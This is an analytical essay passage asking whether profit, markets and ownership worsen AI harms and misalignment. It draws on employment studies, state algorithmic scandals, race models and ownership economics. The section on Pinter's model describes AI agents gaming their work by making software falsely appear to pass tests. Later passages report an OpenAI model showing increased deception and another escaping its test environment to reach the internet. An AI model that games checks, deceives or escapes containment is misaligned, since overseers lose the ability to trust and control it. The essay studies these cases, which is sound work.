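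In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month, up to June 2026, and found no general loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample had grown by about 6 per cent since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Employment had grown by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those in which AI could do most of the tasks.

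Since 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. The Bank of Korea has found a similar pattern. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 94 per cent of the loss was in industries highly exposed to AI.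 Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the American gap. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and part of their later decline reversed that boom. The estimated gap also shrinks by about half when they control for the share of people in each occupation who went to college. That could mean something else has hurt graduates, or that AI is best at the sort of knowledge people learn in college. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs.

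Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a government survey of households. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made no difference. Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a waiter disappears from the payroll of an exposed occupation, but he isn't unemployed. The household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than payroll records do, so it could miss a modest rise.

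Economists disagree about pay as well. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations and no detectable loss of jobs. They take this as a sign that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer jobs for young workers and little difference in basic pay. A Marxist could explain either result, since employers save money whether they hold down wages or employ fewer people.

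None of these economists compared employers who seek profit with employers who don't, so their figures can't show how much of the change the profit motive caused. A better test would follow hiring at companies, charities and government offices that had adopted the same software. For now, the case for blaming profit depends on the plausible argument that a company has reason to cut its wage bill even in a good year, because its owners keep the savings. A government office has less reason to do so while its budget is steady, but it may leave just as many posts empty if ministers tell it to cut spending.

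### Data workers and data centres

Chatbots depend on people who label examples and rate answers. In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI needed the labels for a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. The workers' employer, the contractor Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour and said this also had to cover its other costs.

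The filter helped ChatGPT behave as OpenAI wanted, so these workers were doing alignment work. More of this work would mean more hours of reading about abuse, unless software took over the job. The harm came from the workers' pay and conditions, which a better-behaved chatbot does not improve.

The profit motive gave both companies a reason to keep pay low, but university researchers have used cheap labour too. The academics who built ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that helped transform image recognition, recruited tens of thousands of people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small tasks for small fees. Kotaro Hara and colleagues later estimated that the median worker on the site earned about $2 an hour. The academics weren't trying to profit from the labels. They had millions of pictures to label on a limited grant, and the site offered them workers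 at that price. A public laboratory could pay more, but only if it were required to or given the money.

AI's use of electricity and water is a different problem, because a model needs the same power whoever owns the computers. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected the figure to reach about 945 by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres of water for cooling in 2023. Power stations used roughly twelve times as much water to generate electricity for those data centres. These figures cover all data-centre computing, of which AI is only a part.

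The owners of AI companies decide how much computing to do. Sanders and Schneier point out that the technology doesn't require companies to keep retraining their models at the largest possible scale, or to run them on every web search. They blame market incentives for both, and contrast American companies with Chinese developers who give away smaller, more efficient models.

That comparison is weaker evidence about profit than it looks. Sanders and Schneier describe the Chinese developers as tech giants responding to government incentives, but they are companies too. American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips also give them a reason to economise. A government that feared falling behind might build larger data centres than any company. The profit motive has more effect on who pays. A company that doesn't bear the full cost of a new power line or a depleted aquifer will build more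 than it otherwise would, and charging it that cost would help no matter who owned the company.

### When the operator is a state

Some of the worst harms from automated decisions have come from governments that weren't seeking profit. The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefit, began in 2013 to use a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials checked the riskiest applications by hand, but they couldn't see why a score was high. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back years of benefit over small mistakes, leaving some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

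Misalignment explains at most part of this. If the officials wanted a model that found fraud without regard to nationality, they failed in the same way Ted did. But a perfectly fair model would only have changed which families they picked. The law and the courts had long allowed the authority to reclaim a family's whole benefit over a minor error, and human investigators started many of the cases by treating every customer of a childcare agency as a suspect.

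Australia's Robodebt scheme was even simpler. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and used the result to look for people who had claimed too much benefit. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the second half. Her total income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The government sent her a bill unless she could prove otherwise.

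A state with no interest in profit may still treat people badly to improve its accounts. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". The software used no machine learning, did the arithmetic correctly, and did what the department wanted. No shareholder stood to gain from the claims, but ministers had introduced the scheme to save money.

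A state's aims in war may have little to do with money. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that 123 children were killed. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children.

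The school had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite pictures showed a wall between the two by 2017, and that an American analyst recorded the change in 2019. But the analyst's system wasn't connected to the main database planners used to choose targets. The planners also used Maven, a system from the company Palantir that combines military intelligence and uses AI to help staff process possible targets. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that some staff had relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to catch old or conflicting information, which it failed to do.

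People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to AI. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Zee News also says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself. According to Straight Arrow News, sources told CNN that the targeting systems carried warnings that some records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway to save time. US officials have neither confirmed nor denied this.

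These accounts could both be true, since commanders could have known that a record was old without knowing that the building was now a school. Either way, they were in a hurry. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Pentagon had already cut most of the staff whose job was to protect civilians. AI probably contributed by helping planners produce targets faster than people could check them.

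Maven's failure to flag outdated records counts as misalignment only if its operators had asked for that. If they wanted only a faster way to assemble targets, it worked as intended, and the mistake was to expect more of it. Großmann's warning applies here, because after a disaster both the army and its supplier have reasons to describe the software's purpose in whichever way suits them. Palantir has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target, so such a check was technically possible.

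Legal responsibility is also in dispute. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the American government denies this. Palantir sells Maven for profit, but nobody has produced evidence that its commercial interests led to the strike, and the commanders who approved the target had no profit to make from it.

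Marxists answer that the states in all three cases serve capital even when they make no profit themselves. Marx and Engels called the modern state's executive "a committee for managing the common affairs of the whole bourgeoisie". Later Marxists added that a government needs private investment for its tax revenue and its voters' jobs, so it will try to please investors even if no one orders it to. On this view, harsh benefit rules push people into low-paid work and keep taxes down, while wars protect markets and oil supplies.

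The answer is partly convincing for the Dutch and Australian cases. It would explain why governments used crude software against benefit claimants rather than, say, to check the tax returns of large companies. Another possible explanation is that claimants are an easy target for any state that wants to save money, because they are numerous, their cases look alike, and few of them can afford a lawyer.

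Marxists have to say what would count against their theory if they want to do more than fit each case to it afterwards. One test is to compare how governments treat claimants and companies when both cost the public the same amount. If governments were just as ready to send large companies automated bills on flimsy evidence, and just as slow to withdraw them, it would be hard to argue that they bill claimants this way on behalf of capital. Another test is to look at states with hardly any private capital. Soviet planners, who had no shareholders to satisfy, diverted so much river water to cotton fields that most of the Aral Sea eventually dried up.

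Some Marxists reply that the Soviet Union was a form of capitalism, in which the state replaced private owners and competed with the West. On that view, abolishing private ownership wasn't enough. And if today's governments serve capital, a critic can't expect much from handing AI companies over to them.

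## Whether markets and rivalry make misalignment worse

A company that sells AI has a commercial reason to want direct alignment, because customers can switch suppliers if its systems ignore their instructions. Investors may care too. In September 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the analyst Carolina Milanesi said in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that public investors were being asked to pay for the company's credibility on safety. That month, Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's share sale because he thought safety worries made it a bad time to go public.

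As Lovely's argument implies, this pressure works best on faults that customers can see. A customer may never learn that an agent cheated on its tests, and may not care much if it broke into a stranger's computer to finish her job on time.

### How prices restrain a misaligned agent

Markets might also restrain a misaligned system through wages and prices, even if no customer complains. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) sets out a mathematical model of how this could happen. Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

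In the model, a firm's owner gives an AI agent some computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as making software appear to pass its tests. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task, a proxy that the owner doesn't value. Each extra unit of capacity spent on that task adds less to the score than the one before.

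The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add no more to its score than it would cost in expected profit. If b is the amount it diverts, it stops where

m·Π = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Here Π is the extra profit from another unit of useful work, and m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide disaster. ψ is the agent's interest in its score, and b₀ controls how quickly further diversion stops being worthwhile.

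Suppose ψ = 2, b₀ = 1 and Π = 1. With no risk of disaster, m = 1, so the agent stops where 2/(1 + b) = 1, which gives b = 1. If there is instead a 25 per cent chance of a disaster that would destroy 80 per cent of income, firms expect to keep only 80 per cent of their profit, so m = 0.8. The agent then stops where 2/(1 + b) = 0.8, and b rises to 1.5.

Π is fixed in those figures, but it would rise if agents throughout the economy diverted more. Firms would have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they would want fewer workers, and wages would fall. Cheaper labour would make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. The higher Π would then lead each agent to divert less, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. If Π rose to 1.1 in the example, the agent would divert about 1.27 instead of 1.5.

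This discipline depends on the agent's own interest in profit. Pinter suggests that an agent might care about profit because the firm's revenue pays for its computing, but an agent that cared only about its score would ignore the change in wages. The restraint is also only partial, since output still falls when agents divert more, and both workers and owners end up with less.

Shared risk weakens the restraint. Pinter assumes that a disaster, such as the Hugging Face break-in or a fault that spreads between firms through shared systems, becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total. No single agent is big enough to change the risk noticeably, so each one ignores its own contribution. A disaster would reduce the firm's income but not the agent's score. A coding agent, for example, gets credit for passing a test today even if the firm loses money tomorrow. A higher risk therefore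 makes useful work less attractive to the agents, so they divert more capacity, which raises the risk further.

If this feedback is strong, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, agents might divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. Agents who expect little diversion also expect profits to survive, so they do mostly useful work, while agents who expect a lot of diversion think profits will probably vanish, so they have little reason to earn them. The middle level is unstable because a small error in what agents expect would grow.

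That example assumes a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of output. To find more plausible figures, Pinter asked four language models for estimates and collected 12 sets of answers. All their central estimates implied a single outcome, with agents diverting 1 to 7 per cent of capacity and a yearly chance of disaster of at most 1.3 per cent. The feedback from shared risk increased diversion by at most about an eighth of a percentage point. These figures rest on AI models' guesses about AI models, and Pinter says a next step would be to use data on real agents' behaviour.

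### When private investment is excessive

An owner deciding how much AI to install takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. But if every owner installs more, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages agents to divert more capacity, making a disaster more likely. Pinter proves that in an economy with one industry, where agents divert some capacity and this feedback isn't too strong, people would be better off if all firms cut their investment slightly. In his example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, but about 0.86 would be best.

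The problem in this result comes from having many separate investors, though an ownership critic might cite it. Publicly owned firms would also invest too much if each took wages and risk as given. Pinter's social planner cannot control the agents any better than private investors can, and does better only because it counts the effects of investment on everyone.

With two industries, private firms can also invest too little. Suppose one industry makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers want both together. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, which draws software firms' AI agents back to useful work. In Pinter's main example, software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 per cent. The improvement in software therefore outweighs the small extra diversion in devices,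 and people would be better off if device makers invested more.

This makes policy harder, because in the same example a small tax on AI capacity in software raises welfare, but one on capacity in devices lowers it. Taxing both at the same rate raised welfare in all 27 versions of the example that Pinter tried. The case for more investment disappears if consumers can easily substitute one product for the other, because a shortage of software then raises its price much less.

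The model has several strong assumptions:

- Firms are small and, within each industry, identical. The number of workers is fixed.
- Firms cannot produce anything without some useful AI, so an agent that cares about profit never diverts everything.
- Owners know what their agents want but cannot enforce how they use the capacity.
- A disaster reduces profit but not the agent's score. If it reduced both by the same proportion, the feedback would vanish.
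- Workers and owners lose the same share of their income in a disaster, and some income survives.

Pinter relaxes some of these assumptions. If owners can pay for better checks, such as hidden tests, shifting a little money from new capacity to checks makes people better off. He also considers a single AI controller that runs the agents of many firms. It would account more for the risk to those firms, but also for the fact that diversion lowers their wage bills, so total diversion could rise or fall.

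None of Pinter's agents resists its owner or tries to acquire more capacity, so the model leaves out the behaviour MIRI fears most. The model is more useful for thinking about agents that cheat at work, which companies already have.

### Racing for a single prize

The firms in Pinter's model gain nothing by finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything.

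Each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care which of them succeeds, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

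In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But lower safety also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

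| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. The risk falls when capability matters more, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

Information can also increase the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it is otherwise unlikely to win. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams increases the risk, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters enough, extra teams make it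 less likely that a weak and reckless one will win.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. If a narrow lead improved a team's odds without guaranteeing a win, making every team's capability public would not necessarily be more dangerous than letting each team know only its own.

The teams in this model could be companies, ministries or universities. Ownership could still affect the result through e, because two laboratories with the same owner might not much care which finished first, whereas two companies competing for the same customers would.

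*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects building AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

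This would explain why the heads of AI companies ask for AI to be regulated while spending billions to develop it. Rules that bound everyone would let each company take more care without falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of firms.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* challenges the common comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. One reason to doubt the comparison is that, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that convincingly promises to slow down makes its rivals want to slow down too. If real companies behave like this, the main difficulty is making the promise believable.

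### Evidence from inside the companies

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing, from months to days according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months to examine GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and that the tests had become shorter and less thorough. Both accounts link the cuts to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of its rivals.

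That is fairly strong evidence that competition affected how the company worked. It doesn't show how many faults a longer test would have found.

That month OpenAI also loosened its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is too risky to release. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first have to announce the adjustment and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with those conditions, a rival's carelessness could now give OpenAI a reason to lower its own standards, much as it does in the race model.

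Several researchers have left over the direction of their companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler had left OpenAI and thought the laboratories were taking a very risky gamble. It also quoted Jan Leike's complaint on leaving OpenAI in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 the researcher Sharma left Anthropic and described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI at about the same time over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that the need for advertising revenue would weaken the company's promises to users. Like Mark's, her complaint is about a system that serves its owner too well, not one that disobeys.

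The best-known resignation is that of Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee who left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months. In a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had no stake in the company's value.

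Coxon's account is weaker evidence of cut corners than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also didn't think Anthropic was racing mainly for money. He thought its staff understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. A publicly owned laboratory could reason the same way about a foreign one.

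Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, agreed with Coxon about the danger but defended the company. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thought the risk from current models was low. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Coxon considered the company's efforts sincere. But he did not believe any company could build superhuman AI responsibly unless governments intervened or all the companies slowed down together.

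David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its most advanced models, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company's habit of releasing systems and then finding and fixing their faults makes failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

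Robinson blamed a culture of extreme confidence more than profit. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection. But he also thought stronger safety incentives would have to come from outside the companies, which suggests he didn't expect the market to supply them.

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or withholds models when necessary. It had done both the week before. On 28 September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that OpenAI had also stopped training and testing its most advanced models after one of them escaped its test environment and reached the internet.

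OpenAI's decision not to release Astra shows that a firm under heavy competitive pressure will sometimes give up a product because it is misaligned, as the optimistic account of markets predicts. But OpenAI decided this two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when politicians and the public were watching closely, and it released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. It's hard to tell how much of its caution came from customers and how much from the threat of regulation.

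AI executives themselves have named competition as an obstacle to slowing down. In July, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that companies face intense competitive pressure when they consider slowing down alone. In September, Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists profit, competition at home and abroad, and resistance from President Donald Trump among the reasons a slowdown might not happen.

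Amodei wanted the government to exempt the leading companies from antitrust law so that they could agree on limits. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies should not write the rules under such an exemption. In the race models, having fewer competitors leads to better outcomes, but the surviving companies would gain power over everyone else, as Gomez's objection implies.

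None of this evidence shows that haste made a particular model misaligned. The closest case is the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released despite some of its testers' doubts. There is much better evidence that competition has reduced the time and care companies put into looking for misalignment.

### Whether the race needs capitalism

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the United States could not slow down because China and other countries might overtake it. If that argument is sound, it would apply equally if the government owned every American AI lab.

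Some researchers leave companies out of their models of the AI race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models it as a contest between the United States and China. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, asks why both governments are speeding up while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe, when standard investment theory predicts that people will wait before making a large and very uncertain investment. Tan's explanation is that each side fears the other will reach AGI first. These models show that rivalry between states could be enough to cause a race, but they can't show how two socialist states would behave.

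A country with a planned economy would have its own reasons to build powerful AI. Its army would want better weapons and intelligence, and its planners would want faster growth and better planning software. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. State funds and local governments have since put a great deal of money into AI and chips.

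China is an imperfect test of how AI would develop without markets, though, because private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba built its best-known models. Some observers also think the Communist Party is less interested in AGI than in narrower uses such as facial recognition, which help it keep control. Chinese policy shows that a government can want advanced AI for reasons other than profit, but it doesn't show that China would have moved this fast without markets.

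The Soviet Union is a better test, since it had abolished private ownership of nearly all industry by the end of the 1930s and no shareholders profited from its weapons programmes. It tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and later built thousands more. It also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. That programme employed tens of thousands of people and caused a deadly anthrax leak in 1979.

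Capitalism may still make an AI race faster. A company that replaces its staff with AI keeps the savings and leaves the unemployment to everyone else, while a government has to deal with both. Officials in a planned economy could in theory spend a fifth of national income on data centres, but that would not make them rich, and they might worry about unrest. A government also has more reason than a company to pay to prevent disasters, because more of the people who would suffer are its own citizens. The Soviet programmes suggest that leaders give these concerns less weight when they believe the country's survival is at stake.

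Marxists reply that capitalist competition drives the rivalry between states. Lenin argued in 1916 that large firms outgrow their home markets, and that their governments fight over territory, raw materials and places to invest. American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China fit this account quite well, since they protect American companies' lead as well as the American army's. Trump defended AI partly as a source of "unbelievable growth". On this view, the Soviet Union built its bomb because it was surrounded by hostile capitalist powers, some of which had sent troops against it during its civil war.

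The reply works better for the atomic bomb than for biological weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the Soviet programme reached its greatest size. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were lying, so mistrust was enough to keep the Soviet Union expanding its programme after the United States had stopped. Also in 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other on their border, although both countries had nuclear weapons and neither had a significant capitalist class.

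A Marxist who considers both countries state capitalist can still blame capitalism for that fight. But "capitalist" then describes almost any state that competes with another, including any socialist state that had an enemy. Rivalry between states is also much older than capitalism, as the wars between Athens and Sparta show. It is more defensible to say that capitalism adds companies, money and commercial motives to a rivalry that could exist without it.

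Removing the companies could then make the race safer or more dangerous. In the simplest version of Armstrong and his co-authors' model, with μ = 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If two governments took them over and each regarded the other's success as a disaster, the risk would fall to 50 per cent. But if the companies' enmity had been 0.3, the takeover would have raised the risk from 33 to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in the model, having fewer competitors may not reduce the risk if they are much more afraid of losing.

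Governments can also reduce that fear by agreement. Amodei compares a limit on the pace of AI to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed those treaties without changing their economic systems. They could count each other's missile silos from space, but it is much harder to see from outside what a data centre is training.

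## Whether a different owner would be safer

If a government bought one of the leading AI laboratories, its engineers would train models much as before, but nobody in charge would keep the money saved by cutting corners, and nobody would get rich from improving the product. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, worked out when this trade-off benefits the public. Their main example was prisons, which a state can run itself or pay a company to run.

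### When public ownership should do better

Who owns a prison matters because no contract can cover everything, such as how many guards will be enough on every future night. The owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, a power economists call residual control rights. If a government could write down everything it wanted from a prison and check that it got it, ownership wouldn't matter, because a company and a public warden would have to do the same things.

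In the model, a manager can put effort into raising quality and into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality. A private owner can cut costs without the government's approval. He keeps the whole saving, while the public bears the loss of quality. If he wants to be paid for an improvement, he has to negotiate with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of change, so she has to take the loss of quality into account. But she receives only part of any gain, and her part shrinks if the government could replace her and still use her idea.

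In the model, the private owner therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the public manager does too little of both. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower.

An invented example compares the two effects. An AI laboratory can skip some of its tests, which saves it £10 million and costs the public £h million in expected harm. It can also make an improvement that is worth £12 million to the public and takes £4 million of effort. A private owner skips the tests. He also makes the improvement, because his half of the gain is £6 million. If the government could get half the improvement's value without the public manager, she would bargain with it over only the other half and get £3 million. That is less than her effort costs, so she doesn't make the improvement. We assume she doesn't skip the tests either.

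Private ownership then yields 10 − h + 12 − 4, or 18 − h, and public ownership yields 0. Public ownership is better only when h is more than 18.

If h is 15, the harm from skipping the tests exceeds the savings, but the public is still £3 million better off with the private owner because of the improvement. Making the improvement and keeping the tests would be best, yielding £8 million. A law requiring the tests could achieve that under private ownership, if officials knew which tests to require and could check that the company ran them properly. A public manager with stronger reasons to make the improvement could also achieve it, and public ownership would then be better whenever h exceeded 10.

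The main version of Hart and colleagues' model assumes that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves, which excludes values of h above 10, though they say the other case is easy to analyse. Even in the main version, public ownership can be better if the damage nearly cancels the saving and either improvements hardly matter or public managers have nearly as much reason to make them as private owners do.

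For an AI laboratory, h depends on how likely the skipped tests were to prevent an accident and how bad the accident would be. If skipping them raised the chance of a £20 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, h would be 20 and public ownership would be slightly better. If it raised the chance by 0.05 percentage points, h would be 10 and private ownership would be better by £8 million. Nobody can estimate the risks of a new model precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

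Even someone who fears extinction could think h is small, because h measures only the harm that cutting corners adds. If MIRI is right that a superintelligence could behave well in every test and turn on people later, skipping the tests might add very little to the danger, even if the system was likely to kill everyone. The improvement in the example could also be a better method of alignment, and a public manager with little reason to develop one would then leave people less safe.

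In Hart and colleagues' theory, private suppliers do best when customers buy for themselves, can judge quality and can easily switch suppliers, because a supplier then loses money whenever quality falls. Customers give an AI company much less reason to prevent harm to people who don't use its products.

The theory also assumes that the government wants what is best for the public. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption by considering a corrupt politician who sells too much because buyers will bribe him for a cheap deal, and another who keeps too much in public hands because he can give jobs to his supporters. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes public managers' weak incentives to another cause, soft budgets, which means that a government is more willing to cover their losses. A soft budget could let an AI laboratory delay a release, but it could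 also let the laboratory spend years without making progress. None of these versions covers a government that wants a dangerous product for its own use.

### Nursing homes, utilities and reactors

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when such firms bought American nursing homes. Its data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 bought by private equity firms. It followed 4.2 million patients who came for short stays under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

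A simple comparison found that deaths rose by about 2 per cent after a private equity firm bought a home. But the homes took in healthier patients after they were sold, which made the care look better than it was. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between patients' houses and the homes that private equity firms owned. Patients who live closer to such a home are more likely to go there, but distance has little to do with how ill they are. With this method, they found that going to a home owned by a private equity firm raised the chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by 11 per cent.

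They also found a likely reason. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3 per cent less time on each patient. Meanwhile the homes' interest payments more than tripled. Some patients did slightly better under the new owners, and the homes employed more registered nurses for the sickest. But every home in the study was for-profit before the sale, so the results show that one type of private owner can be worse than another, not how a public owner would compare.

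*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private owners using federal records for about 3,100 American power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,300 water utilities. Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 per cent more likely than similar private ones to be in breach of the Clean Air Act, and about 20 per cent more likely to be in serious breach. Public water utilities committed about 14 per cent more health violations and 29 per cent more violations of the rules on testing water and reporting the results. That testing and reporting is the closest thing in these studies to an AI laboratory's safety tests.

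In absolute terms, the extra health violations amount to only one per utility every 50 years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility in the air pollution records, not just power plants and hospitals, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant.

They attribute the gap to politics. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade elected officials to pay for it. Regulators also have less power over public bodies. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the people the regulator is meant to protect, and no regulator can close a town's only water supply. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the air law were about 20 per cent less likely to be fined than private ones. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court rulings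 over its Tellico Dam and then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

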